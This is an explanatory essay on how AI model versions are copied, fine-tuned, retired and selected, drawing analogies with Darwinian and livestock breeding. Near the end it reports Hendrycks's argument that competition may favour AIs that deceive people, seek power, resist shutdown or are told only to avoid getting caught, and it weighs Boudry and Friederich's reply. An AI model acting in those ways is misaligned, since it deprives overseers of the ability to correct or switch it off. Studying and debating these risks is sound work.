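# Artificial selection of AI models by developers and users

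## How AI models are copied, changed and retired, and what could count as fitness

In artificial selection, people decide which variants reproduce. Farmers practise it on cattle and wheat, and several researchers now describe the development of artificial intelligence in similar terms. An AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, consists mainly of its weights, which are billions of numbers that are set during training and can be copied exactly. Customers use some models heavily and ignore others. The companies and laboratories that develop models give computing power to some, withdraw others, and build new models out of old ones. How closely this resembles breeding depends largely on whether developers select models with a result in mind or merely follow market demand.

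A model version is a fixed set of weights that its developer releases under one name. A lineage is a version and the versions that people derive from it by training it further, merging it with another model or replacing it with a successor.

### The life of one model version

To train a version of a model, researchers choose a network design, a body of text and other data, and a budget of computing power. A program then has the network predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one), measures the error, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, an enormous number of times. Further training on graded answers turns the text predictor into an assistant. People choose the data, the grading and when to stop, but not the individual changes to the weights.

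During training, the program saves snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, and a team may try several variants of the last stages of training. Staff compare the candidates on ability, safety and running cost, then choose one. The rest stay on a disk, and customers never use most of them. The developer alone makes this choice, but does so with a guess about what customers want.

The developer also decides whether and how to release the version. In a closed release, the weights stay on machines that the developer owns or rents, and customers send requests over the internet. In an open release, anyone may download the weights. A government can forbid either kind of release.

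To serve a model, machines load its weights into the memory of one or more specialised chips. Each loaded set is a running copy, and a popular version needs many. Operators add copies when requests rise and shut them down when requests fall, so customers largely determine the number. But the developer limits their influence by setting the price, the caps on use, the total supply of chips and the default version in its app. Customers who never change the default have hardly chosen which version they use.

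Other people can also change the version. Fine-tuning continues the training on a small set of specialised data, such as legal contracts, and produces new weights close to the old ones. Anyone with the chips can fine-tune a model if its weights are open, but otherwise the developer has to offer fine-tuning as a service. Averaging the weights of two related models produces a merge, which has two parents. Distillation trains one model on another's answers, which passes on behaviour without copying any weights. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, treats specialising, retraining on the output of peers and averaging weights as sexual and asexual forms of reproduction. He tested the analogy in an exact inheritance model, small trained networks and large language models, and found that it generally held, with some biases specific to each architecture.

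To build a successor, the developer may continue from the old weights or start again from random numbers, while keeping the data, code, staff and brand. If customers call the model by a general name instead of a version number, the developer can point that name at the new weights overnight, moving traffic to the successor without anyone outside the company choosing to switch.

Developers deprecate a model version when they announce that they will withdraw it, and retire it when they stop serving it. For a closed version, the developer makes both decisions, and retirement ends every running copy even if many people still want to use it. The weights may remain in storage, so a retired version can in principle come back. An open version can't be retired in this sense because other people have the weights. Its developer can stop supporting it, but it falls out of use only as those people lose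 interest.

### What Lewontin's conditions require

The usual test for evolution by natural selection comes from three principles that the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals in a population differ (variation), different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction), and parents and offspring correlate in how much each contributes to later generations (heredity). Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the process.

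Lewontin's conditions for selection require neither genes nor scarce resources. He counted cultural inheritance as sufficient, and two strains of bacteria in an excess of broth undergo selection as long as one divides faster than the other. Similarly, while the supply of computing power grows, selection can occur between two rival AI models even if both are gaining users.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applied the conditions for natural selection to AI. Models vary because armies, companies and private users want different things and adapt models accordingly. In place of heredity, he uses "retention", meaning that each iteration tends to resemble the one before. He argues that retention doesn't require literal reproduction and occurs even when developers train a model from scratch, because they reuse the architectures, data sets and training environments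 that worked last time. Differential reproduction occurs because people copy and imitate some models more than others.

Hendrycks regards retention as clearly satisfied, which is a little hasty. Lewontin required a correlation in *fitness* between parent and offspring, and resemblance does not guarantee one. A successor can share its parent's design and most of its data and still attract few users. Lewontin's condition holds only if the successors of widely used versions tend to be widely used themselves. Perhaps they do, but part of the reason may lie outside the weights, in the app, default setting and sales contracts that both versions shared. The condition would still hold, because Lewontin specified no mechanism, but the process would then favour a place in a widely installed app at least as much as any trait of the model.

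The word "selection" also has two meanings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, some writers use it for one cause within Darwin's process, while Lewontin and his successors use it for the whole cycle of variation, inheritance and reproduction. A developer that retires a model version has selected in the first, narrower sense. Evolution follows only if the traits that distinguished the surviving versions from the retired one carry over into later models.

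In all these cases, people or their software do the copying. Some small models can copy themselves. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a language model could reproduce itself with heritable variation, which met two of the conditions. A much larger model had written its "genome". The researchers' minimal ancestor already copied itself too well for any improvement to be visible, so they had to build a deliberately poor replicator to look for selection.

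### Levels of selection

Most of Lewontin's paper is about how the same principles apply to molecules, cells, organisms and whole populations, and how selection at one level can oppose selection at another. In one of his examples, a red mutant of the mould *Aspergillus*, mutant particles crowd out the normal ones inside the mould, but a mould with only mutant particles dies.

Selection of AI models can be studied on at least five levels: the updates within a training run, the choice among checkpoints, competition among released versions, the survival of lineages, and the survival of developers. Success on one level can conflict with success on another. A cheap new version may draw customers away from the same company's expensive one, so the new version succeeds while the company earns less and falls behind other developers. When a company goes bankrupt, every closed version that only it serves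 may disappear, including those that customers liked.

It is doubtful that updates within training belong on the list. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) liken gradient descent on one model to the biological development of a single organism. They compare the forces that govern an organism's survival and replication to the choices of developers, consumers and regulators, which determine what people use, copy or ban. But they depart from this division shortly afterwards, calling gradient descent the most salient selection pressure in building today's most powerful systems. They suggest that replacing systems based on their performance after deployment could become more relevant in future.

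Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, separates training from evolution more firmly. He classes training as "developmental optimisation" and reserves evolution for whole trained models and their lineages, which people copy, modify, retain, distil or abandon. His reading is more useful here because a gradient update changes a single set of weights, not a population in which some weights leave more copies than others. When a developer chooses among finished checkpoints, there is such a population, though it is small and the developer is the only selector.

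Unlike an embryo, a fine-tuned model starts with everything its parent learned. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes these two kinds of inheritance. In what Lo and Zhao call Darwinian evolution, each lineage has a fixed behaviour and only the proportions of the lineages change. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on the improvement. In their model, Darwinian evolution can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare, and inherited learning removes that obstacle.

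A trait that strengthens from one model version to the next is not by itself evidence of selection among versions, because training can produce the same trend. Suppose each new assistant flatters its users more than the last. Customers may have left the blunter versions, or the developer may have trained on ratings that rewarded flattery, which could happen without any version losing customers.

Selectors also differ in what they intend. Charles Darwin distinguished two kinds of human selection in *Selection by Man*, a chapter of his 1868 book *The Variation of Animals and Plants under Domestication*. In methodical selection, a person systematically tries to modify a breed toward a predetermined standard. In unconscious selection, people keep the individuals they value most and destroy the rest, without intending to alter the breed. Natural selection acts through the struggle for existence,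 without a human chooser. A developer that rejects checkpoints for failing a written specification selects methodically, while customers who renew a subscription because they like the answers select unconsciously. Darwin warned that unconscious selection blends into methodical selection and that only extreme cases can be clearly distinguished. Whether any of this makes AI models "domesticated" is disputed.

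### Seven things one might count

Hendrycks defines the fitness of an AI system as its degree of propagation. A cattle breeder can measure propagation by counting calves, but for an AI model there are several possible measures, which may give different results. The table gives figures for two invented models over one day on their developers' own servers. Sparrow is a small, cheap, open model, and Heron is a large, expensive, closed one.

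| Measure | What it counts | Sparrow | Heron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running copies | Sets of weights loaded and answering requests | 3,000 | 600 |
| Tokens served | Text that the model processes | 900 billion | 60 billion |
| Revenue | Income, at $0.20 and $10 per million tokens | $180,000 | $600,000 |
| Share | Part of the two models' combined tokens; of their combined revenue | 94%; 23% | 6%; 77% |
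| Compute received | Chips that serve the model | 3,000 | 9,600 |
| Derivatives | Fine-tunes and merges that other people publish | 400 | 0 |
| Influence on successors | What later models take over from it | No agreed unit | No agreed unit |

Sparrow is fifteen times as fit as Heron if fitness is measured in tokens, but Heron is more than three times as fit as Sparrow if it is measured in revenue. Both rankings are valid, and which one matters depends on what the selector is short of. A developer short of chips might care most about revenue per chip, which is nearly the same for the two models, at $60 and $62.50 a day.

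Developers decide how much compute to allocate to a model, and a large allocation may reflect heavy demand or a developer's faith in a product that few people want. Compute allocation is therefore weak evidence of who is selecting. Counting derivatives suits open models but necessarily gives a closed model a count near zero. The count also depends on good records. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on the sharing site Hugging Face, builds family trees from links between one parent and one child, but acknowledges that many models may be related without such links. It compares merges to marriages between families and leaves their effect for further work.

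A model's influence on its successors is probably closest to what a biologist would want to measure, but it is also the hardest to observe. Heron has no published derivatives. But if Sparrow's developer, a rival, trained the next Sparrow on Heron's answers, the new model would inherit much of Heron's behaviour, and counting Heron's copies or sales would not reveal this.

Dalla Riva instead equates fitness with performance across many benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. Benchmark performance may cause models to propagate, depending on whether people respond to it. This definition avoids circular reasoning, because if fitness just means propagation, "fitter models spread more" is true by definition and explains nothing. Most of these measures define fitness by copies or use, and anyone using them still has to find out which traits go with fitness.

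### Growth and share

Whichever quantity one counts, the arithmetic of competition is the same. Give each model a growth factor, its amount at the end of a period divided by its amount at the start. Then:

new share = old share × growth factor ÷ average growth factor

The average weights each model's growth factor by its old share. The equation follows from arithmetic alone. A model's new amount is its old amount times its growth factor, and the new total is the old total times the average factor. Dividing the model's new amount by the new total gives its new share.

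Suppose that three models together serve 100 billion tokens a day, and that a month later the total is 160 billion.

| Model | Tokens at start | Share at start | Growth factor | Tokens after a month | Share after a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 billion | 50% | 1.2 | 60 billion | 37.5% |
| B | 30 billion | 30% | 1.6 | 48 billion | 30% |
| C | 20 billion | 20% | 2.6 | 52 billion | 32.5% |

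The average growth factor is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 2.6 = 1.6. Model A's *absolute* fitness, the growth in its own amount, is 1.2, so it serves a fifth more text than before. Its *relative* fitness is 1.2 ÷ 1.6 = 0.75, so its share fell by a quarter. Model B grew by 60%, the same as the average, so its share did not change.

If the three factors hold for another month, the average rises to 1.775, because the fast-growing C now makes up more of the total. B's share slips to 27%, although nothing about B has changed, because a model's relative fitness depends on the other models as well as on its own growth. This can affect which versions a developer retires. A developer with spare chips may keep A, which is still growing. If chips are scarce, the developer may consider retiring A despite its growth, because C could use the same chips.

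The rise in the average, 0.175, equals the variance of the growth factors (0.28) divided by their mean (1.6). Fisher's fundamental theorem is based on this equality, and Hendrycks cites the theorem for the claim that adaptation is faster where there is more variation. The equality holds for a fixed set of models with constant growth factors. If new variants keep arriving, the average can also fall. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), programs design their successors in a branching tree without merges, and fitness need not increase over time unless one of two further conditions holds.

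Growth factors in a real market are unlikely to stay constant. Lo and Zhao let theirs depend on the state of the environment, which changes at random from one generation to the next. A lineage that always makes the same choice grows while conditions suit it and dies out when they change. Because growth compounds, they score a lineage by the average logarithm of its growth factor. A version whose use doubles one month and halves the next is back where it started, even though the plain average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25.

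Dalla Riva lists the departures from his assumptions that would most undermine his model: success that depends strongly on which rivals are present, rapid change in the tasks people bring, and engineering that changes the objective rather than the speed of the search. He considers his assumptions more plausible for laboratory populations of tiny models than for commercial markets. Where they fail, the share equation still describes what happened in a given month but predicts the next month poorly.

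As long as a model's growth factor stays above zero, its share can shrink indefinitely without reaching zero. A developer retires a closed version by setting this factor to zero on a date it chooses. Before that date, the factor depends on both what customers want and the developer's prices, defaults and supply of chips, so the factor alone is not enough to tell whose decision changed it. The two influences are easier to separate when demand and the developer's decisions conflict, as when a developer withdraws a version whose use is still rising or keeps running one that almost nobody uses.

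## What animal and plant breeding shows about a selector's intentions

Breeders have selected animals and plants for thousands of years, and for about a century they have kept good records of the results. They often got the trait they wanted, sometimes with damage they had not foreseen. In other cases, people changed a species without trying to. This history gives some idea of how far a selector's intentions determine the outcome.

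### Darwin's argument from the pigeon loft

Darwin began *The Origin of Species* (1859) with farms, gardens and pigeon lofts, where readers could check his observations. Radick (2023), in *Origin's Chapter I*, lays out the argument. Domestic animals vary, and their offspring inherit many of the variations. Breeders mate the individuals that differ slightly in a direction they like, and over generations the small differences add up. Wild organisms also vary and pass on their differences, and the struggle for existence determines which of them reproduce. Darwin argued that natural selection can therefore produce new varieties, as breeders do, and also new species.

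Darwin's main example was the domestic pigeon. A fantail has thirty or even forty tail feathers, while a normal pigeon has twelve or fourteen. Darwin thought an ornithologist who took the domestic breeds for wild birds would count at least twenty species, yet he argued that all the breeds descended from the rock pigeon. When he crossed white fantails with black barbs, and then crossed their offspring, one grandchild was blue with the rock pigeon's black wing bars.

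The best breeders could aim for a particular result. Sir John Sebright used to say that he could produce any given feather in three years but needed six for head and beak. Darwin nevertheless considered unconscious selection more important for his purposes than methodical selection. Two breeders, Buckley and Burgess, kept flocks of Leicester sheep from the same stock for over fifty years without introducing other blood. Neither wanted a new breed, but the flocks came to look like different varieties. Darwin also doubted that anyone had set out to create the fantail pigeon. He thought the first person to favour a bird with a slightly larger tail had no idea how its distant descendants would look. Such a breed may come entirely from deliberate choices made by people who did not intend to produce it.

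Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently, rejected the comparison with breeding in 1858, arguing that domestic animals depend on human care and vary in ways that could never persist in the wild. *Artificial Selection and Domestication* (Gregory 2009) recounts that he later softened this view. Gibson (2025) raises another difficulty, that nature had no plausible counterpart to the breeder's strict control of mating. Darwin also played down two techniques that many breeders of his time thought essential, crossing different breeds and mating close relatives. These objections weaken breeding as a model of nature, but they also show that a breeder makes many decisions besides choosing the best animals.

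### Whether artificial selection is a separate kind

*A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) calls the contrast between artificial and natural selection a false dichotomy and an unfortunate legacy of Darwin's analogy. It argues that much of domestication began without intent. Dry rice farming attracted red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, more than 500 years before chickens became part of people's diets. Measurements of ancient grain suggest that large grains arose from competition between seedlings in the fields, not from farmers seeking higher yields.

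The objection is right about the mechanism. As Gregory explains, methodical, unconscious and natural selection all consist of differences in reproduction that depend on heritable traits. They differ only in why some individuals reproduce and others do not, but that difference matters in practice. A breeder who stops liking large tails can reverse the selection next season, whereas a farmer who dislikes large seeds has to change how the seedlings grow or start choosing seeds.

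Scholars disagree just as much about what domestication is. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, sorted about fifty published definitions by nine criteria, including benefit to humans, intentional breeding, control, ownership and a minimum length of time. They kept only two criteria: the change must be heritable, and it must occur in a population. Their definition covers any such change that results from interactions with humans, so it includes garden weeds and some birds at feeders. Lord and colleagues instead call a population domestic if it cannot sustain itself outside an environment that human activity creates.

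These definitions classify familiar animals very differently:

| What makes a population domestic | Kept horses | House sparrows | Fur-farm foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans control its life and reproduction | Yes | No | Yes |
| It cannot persist without a human-made environment | No | Yes | No |
| It has changed heritably through contact with humans | Yes | Yes, if the change is heritable | Yes |

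Horses and foxes both fail the second test, because horse herds can live without people and escaped farm foxes can thrive in the wild. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* (2025), a scientific opinion on fur animals, uses a narrower version of the first definition. It requires genetic change in response to life under human supervision, so taming one captive animal doesn't count.

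Control of reproduction is the most useful criterion for determining who selects, so "domesticated" below means that people control a population's reproduction. Domesticated animals need not be tame or safe, since people bred gamecocks to fight. This definition also excludes many animals that most people would call domestic. Lord and colleagues report that between 76% and 83% of the world's dogs live outside direct human control. A domesticated population becomes feral when people no longer control its reproduction, as happened with Australia's dingoes, which descend from domestic dogs.

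### How much of a breeder's choice reaches the offspring

Animal breeders predict the result of one generation of selection with the breeder's equation:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the chosen parents' average for a trait minus the average of the whole population they came from. The response is the offspring's average minus that population average. Heritability, in this equation, is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from the additive effects of genes, which parents pass on reliably.

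Suppose a flock averages 100 units on some trait, the chosen parents average 110, and heritability is 0.3. The response to selection is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the offspring should average 103. They don't inherit the other 7 units because many of the parents owed their high scores to good feed, luck or combinations of genes that break up in reproduction. If heritability were zero, the offspring should average 100 even if the breeder kept only the best tenth of the flock.

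The breeder's equation does not include the selector's intention, so a farmer, a hawk or a disease that removed the same animals would produce the same response. A breeder can still choose the trait, improve the measurements and raise the selection differential by keeping fewer parents. The equation's prediction is most reliable for one generation, because heritability depends on the population and its environment and can fall as selection reduces genetic variation.

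Selection also changes traits that nobody selected. One gene can affect several traits (pleiotropy), and genes close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together (linkage). Darwin called the general pattern "correlation of growth", and one of his examples was deafness in blue-eyed cats. Radick notes that such ties limit a breeder's freedom, because changing one part may unavoidably change another. The expected side effect in trait Y of selecting on trait X is:

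correlated response = i × √(heritability of X) × √(heritability of Y) × genetic correlation × standard deviation of Y

Here *i* is the selection differential for X, measured in standard deviations, and the genetic correlation runs from −1 to 1. In an invented dairy herd, milk yield has a standard deviation of 1,000 kg and a heritability of 0.36. Fertility, scored in points, has a standard deviation of 10 and a heritability of 0.04, and its genetic correlation with yield is −0.4. If roughly the top fifth of animals by milk yield become parents, their average yield is 1.4 standard deviations above the herd mean. In one generation, yield rises by 0.36 × 1,400 = 504 kg, while fertility changes by 1.4 × 0.6 × 0.2 × (−0.4) × 10 = −0.67 points.

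A farmer would hardly notice a loss of 0.67 points in one generation amid the ordinary variation between cows, but after ten generations at the same rate, the loss would total 6.7 points.

### Foxes bred for tameness

The most famous experiment on correlated responses began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev started breeding silver foxes in Novosibirsk. Many domestic animals share features such as floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats, which biologists call the domestication syndrome. People had bred these species for different purposes, but Belyaev reasoned that all the early keepers needed animals that tolerated people. If these shared features were genetically tied to tameness, selecting for tameness alone should produce them.

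Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female foxes from Soviet fur farms. The team at first tested about 100 foxes a year and bred about a dozen, according to Science News' *Fox experiment is replaying domestication in fast-forward*. Dugatkin's *The silver fox domestication experiment* (2018) describes the larger programme, in which researchers tested hundreds of foxes each generation and bred the tamest 10%. Within six generations, some foxes licked the experimenters' hands and whined when people left. By the fifteenth, stress hormone levels were about half those of wild foxes. Floppy ears and curly tails appeared in less than a decade, and Dugatkin concludes that Belyaev's hypothesis was correct. The breeding had reached 58 generations by early 2017, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*.

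Dugatkin describes the founders as effectively wild. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced them to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had bred foxes since the 1880s. Those farmers selected for unusual coats, including white spotting, and their foxes were already unusually friendly. Some adults had floppy ears. The frequencies of the famous traits in Belyaev's foxes were also lower than popular accounts suggest:

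| Trait | Tame line | Unselected line |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

The Canadian history shows that selection for tameness did not create white patches, but it could still have made them more common. A bigger problem is that both lines descended from few animals, so their gene frequencies for coats and tails could have drifted apart by chance. If tameness is linked to the other traits, tamer animals within the tame line should also have more of those traits. Lord and colleagues looked for data showing this and found none.

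*Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* (2021) found that skulls differed more between wild foxes and both farmed lines than between the unselected and tame farmed lines. The samples were small, but much of the change apparently came before Belyaev began selecting for tameness.

Defenders of the syndrome have replied. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020) objects that the critics' criteria are so restrictive that they exclude relatively universal features of domestic animals. *The domestication of the larynx* (2024) points to wild-caught rats, in which selection for tameness alone changed other aspects of behaviour, physiology and brain chemistry. This is good evidence that selecting for one trait can change some others, but weaker evidence for the full syndrome, because white spotting and tameness were not associated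 when researchers mapped their inheritance in rats.

The proposed mechanism is also in dispute. One hypothesis is that tameness comes from a reduced supply of neural crest cells, which migrate through the embryo and contribute to glands, pigment and cartilage. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (2023) instead proposes changes in reproduction as the cause. *The taming of the neural crest* (2016) found that most domesticated mammals show only some of the predicted features. Belyaev clearly bred tamer foxes, but it remains doubtful whether the changes in their ears, tails and coats followed from the tameness.

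### Milk yield and fertility

Dairy cattle are a better documented case of an unwanted correlated response. For decades, American breeders chose bulls mainly by the milk yields of their daughters. The average US cow gave about 2,400 kg of milk in 1950 and about 7,500 kg in 1996. Meanwhile, as W. R. Butler reported in a 1998 review, the share of first inseminations that led to pregnancy fell from about 65% in 1951 to about 40% in 1996.

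Not all of this decline was genetic. Herds grew, feeding changed, and workers had less time to notice when each cow was ready to breed. But geneticists repeatedly found a negative genetic correlation between yield and fertility. A high-yielding cow puts so much energy into milk after calving that she draws on her body reserves, which can delay her next pregnancy.

The heritability of fertility in dairy cows is only a few per cent, which made it easy to mistake infertility for purely a matter of management. Low heritability makes one cow's record a poor guide to her genes, but the average of several hundred daughters can be a good guide to a bull's. Norway, which recorded fertility nationally, began selecting for it in the early 1970s. The United States introduced a genetic evaluation for daughters' pregnancy rate in 2003 and added it to its main breeding index. The genetic decline in American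 Holsteins' fertility stopped and later reversed while milk yields kept rising.

A selection index combines several traits into one score. Lanoy Hazel described the method in *The Genetic Basis for Constructing Selection Indexes* (1943). In its simplest form, the breeder multiplies an animal's predicted genetic merit for each trait by the economic value of one unit of that trait, then adds the results. Suppose a kilogram of milk is worth $0.10 and a point of fertility is worth $30. Bull A is expected to add 800 kg of milk and subtract 2 points of fertility, so he scores 80 − 60 = $20. Bull B is expected to add 500 kg and 1 point, so he scores 50 + 30 = $80. Bull B ranks higher on the index, although a breeder who looked only at milk would choose Bull A.

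A selection index can't remove the genetic correlation between two traits, but it lets breeders look for the exceptional animals that are good at both. Breeders also have to state what they want in order to build one. If they leave fertility out, it gets a weight of zero, and how it changes then depends on its correlations with the traits in the index.

### Broilers that outgrew their legs and hearts

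With broilers, the chickens that farmers raise for meat, breeders selected for fast growth with great success. In *Growth, Livability, and Feed Conversion of 1957 Versus 2001 Broilers* (2003), Havenstein, Ferket and Qureshi separated the effect of breeding from that of better feed. They raised a commercial strain from 2001 alongside a strain that researchers had kept without selection since 1957, and gave each strain both a 1957 and a 2001 diet. These were the average weights at 42 days:

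| Strain | 1957 diet | 2001 diet |
|---|---|---|
| Unselected since 1957 | 539 g | 578 g |
| Commercial in 2001 | 2,126 g | 2,672 g |

The modern diet added only 39 g to the old strain's weight. On the same diet, the commercial birds weighed more than four times as much as the old strain, so most of the increase came from breeding.

Heavy muscles on a young skeleton can deform the legs or make walking difficult. They also need more oxygen, which strains the heart as it pumps blood through the lungs. In some birds the heart fails and fluid collects in the abdomen. *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles et al., 2008) reports walking scores for about 51,000 birds in 176 British flocks. At an average age of 40 days, 27.6% walked poorly and 3.3% could hardly walk. Lighting, diet and crowding also affected the scores, so these figures do not measure the effect of breeding alone.

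Lord and colleagues note in their paper on domestication that broilers also have impaired reproduction unless farmers manage their feed intensively. Companies therefore restrict the diet of the parent birds, which live much longer than the chickens people eat.

Some of this was foreseen. Farmers earned money by weight and sent the birds to slaughter at about six weeks, so a bird that limped in its last days could still be profitable. Breeding companies later began to examine the legs and measure the blood oxygen of potential parent birds. *Twenty-Five Years of Selection for Improved Leg Health in Purebred Broiler Lines* (Kapell et al., 2012) found that the genetic tendency to leg disorders had declined in one company's lines. Leg disorders were correlated with higher body weight, but modestly enough that breeders could improve both leg health and weight. Some of the earlier harm was therefore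 avoidable, and it persisted while buyers were paying for other traits.

### Muir's hens

Egg producers used to keep several hens in a cage, where the birds could peck one another to death. In *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (1996), William Muir of Purdue University tried selecting whole cages of hens instead of individual birds. He housed half-sisters together, left their beaks untrimmed, and kept or rejected each family as a group. Between the second and fourth generations, annual mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%. The number of eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237, mostly because more hens survived to lay.

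Muir and James Craig then compared the new line with a commercial strain whose breeders had selected mainly on individual performance. In cages of twelve hens with intact beaks, 89% of the commercial birds died, against 20% of Muir's. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the strains had different ancestors and producers normally trimmed the commercial birds' beaks. Muir later ran a better-controlled test in Japanese quail, using the same starting population for both selection methods. Body weight rose when he took each bird's effect on its cagemates into account, but not under standard selection on the bird's own merit.

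A hen might lay 5 extra eggs by bullying her eight cagemates, each of which then lays 2 fewer. She would look like the best hen in the cage, but the cage as a whole would produce 11 fewer eggs. If her behaviour is heritable, breeding from the best individual layers produces more bullies in the next generation. Breeding from the most productive cages selects against bullying, especially when cagemates are relatives and tend to share the same genes. Lewontin described this conflict between levels of selection.

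Both kinds of breeder wanted more eggs. They got different birds because one measured the hen and the other measured the cage.

### When breeders got what they wanted

Breeders needed to measure the right trait as well as have good intentions. Darwin thought that close attention to slight differences was probably the most important condition for successful selection. He argued that strawberries had always varied but improved only when gardeners began to pick out slightly better plants and raise seedlings from them. He also noted that people can hardly select what they cannot see, so domestic breeds differ more in outward features than in internal organs. Pedigrees, blood tests and DNA markers have since made many hidden traits selectable.

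Breeders also had to watch traits they were not trying to change. Lord and colleagues give the example of lupins, which became less protected against insects when plant breeders made them more palatable as animal feed. Dog breeders who favoured deformed skeletons produced dogs that rarely have healthy pups without a vet's help. These breeders could see the problem, but correcting it meant giving up some of the look they wanted. A side effect is likely to last when it doesn't harm the selector, or when customers reward the trait that causes it.

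Customers limited what breeders could do, even when the breeders knew better. A company that bred slower-growing, healthier broilers while its rivals sold faster-growing ones would have lost orders unless buyers paid for healthy legs. Its staff could choose the parents of every chick and still be following the market, so control over reproduction does not prove that the breeder chose which traits to breed for.

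But without that control, a breeder could not set a direction. Breeders needed enough animals to choose from and had to be able to afford to discard the rest. Darwin quoted a remark that the sheep in parts of Yorkshire could never improve because poor people owned them in small lots. Pigeons suited breeders unusually well because they multiplied quickly, pairs mated for life even in a shared aviary, and owners could eat the birds they rejected. Cats roamed at night and found their own mates, so even owners who were fond of them rarely kept up a distinct breed.

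## The dispute over whether AI models are domesticated or under natural selection

People decide which AI models to copy, release and withdraw, so most of today's models are domesticated in the sense that they are under human control. The dispute is over how much this control matters. Hendrycks argues that competition leaves developers so little choice that models will evolve much as wild animals did. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that human selectors have a decisive effect on which traits evolve. Two biologists and an AI researcher reply that selectors can lose control of what they breed, especially if they breed it for intelligence.

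### Competition as the selector

Hendrycks argues that welcome traits such as accuracy and low cost could help an AI propagate, but so could merely appearing useful or being hard to switch off. He imagines one AI that is easy to deactivate and another that is tightly integrated into an organisation's daily work. The operator is more likely to deactivate the first, so the second persists. Weak constraints could also help an AI spread. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break the law, and will generally perform better. Companies and armies that adopt the more effective agents beat their rivals, who then copy them. He concludes that over many rounds of this competition, the most influential AIs will tend to be selfish.

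Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that increases an agent's own propagation, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. His examples include an AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless. This definition makes it easier than it looks to conclude that selection favours selfish AIs, because selection favours whatever propagates. Even a popular translation program that puts translators out of work would count as selfish. The narrower and more alarming claim is that competition favours models that deceive people, accumulate power and resist shutdown. That claim needs separate support for each trait, since Hendrycks acknowledges in an appendix that power-seeking and self-preservation can sometimes reduce fitness.

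In the same appendix, he explains why he ignores the distinction between natural and artificial selection. He grants that artificial selection can be powerful when people design a single agent without competitive pressure. But in practice, people who are nominally in control choose what keeps them competitive, so "most artificial selection choices are a function of competition". A developer that selects against selfish traits may make its agents less fit, and others can still build fitter ones. By the time the harm from those agents is obvious, customers may depend on them too much to give them up. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development proceeds by natural selection.

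One of his examples is the web browser. Microsoft gave Internet Explorer a large advantage, since some websites required it and users couldn't remove it. People still left as it fell behind, and Microsoft moved to a new browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome. Microsoft controlled every release of Internet Explorer and ended it after users had largely abandoned it. But its privileged position probably kept it in use years longer than its quality alone would have.

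### Two senses of natural selection

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), object that Hendrycks shifts between two meanings of "natural selection". Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so they apply to dog breeding as well as to evolution in the wild. AI development meets them. But the reason to expect selfish creatures depends on *blind* selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces. Under domestication, Boudry and Friederich write, everything depends on the desires of the breeders. Some breeders produced meek, obedient dogs under Lewontin's conditions by killing dogs that attacked people or refusing to breed from them, while others produced fighting dogs.

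Boudry and Friederich are right that selfishness doesn't follow from Lewontin's conditions, but Hendrycks has a second premise, that competition constrains the breeder. They say he drops the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. He does mention this, but most of the passage is about how competition limits developers' choices. If competition forces developers to breed only the most competitive models, his argument survives the objection about Lewontin's conditions. The remaining questions are how tightly competition constrains developers and whether it rewards the traits he fears.

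Boudry and Friederich use the "Darwinian spaces" that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith described in a 2009 book to show how AI differs from wild populations. Godfrey-Smith places a population along several dimensions according to how closely it resembles the paradigm cases of natural selection, rather than simply classifying it as evolving by natural selection or not. Empires are a marginal case because they grow at different rates but have no clear births. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they multiply without mutating.

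| Dimension | Paradigm case in nature | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Undirected mutation and recombination | Largely changes that engineers plan |
| Inheritance | From a small number of parents | From earlier versions, rivals and published research |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | From small adjustments to complete redesigns |
| Causes of success | Mainly the individual's own traits | The model's traits, but also prices, default settings and contracts |
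| Selection | Blind | Guided by people's aims |

Boudry and Friederich list the causes of success as a dimension but do not place AI on it. The table's entry for AI on that dimension is based on developers' influence over how customers encounter a model. Boudry and Friederich consider the last dimension the most important, because an intelligent selector changes what succeeds even if the variation is random.

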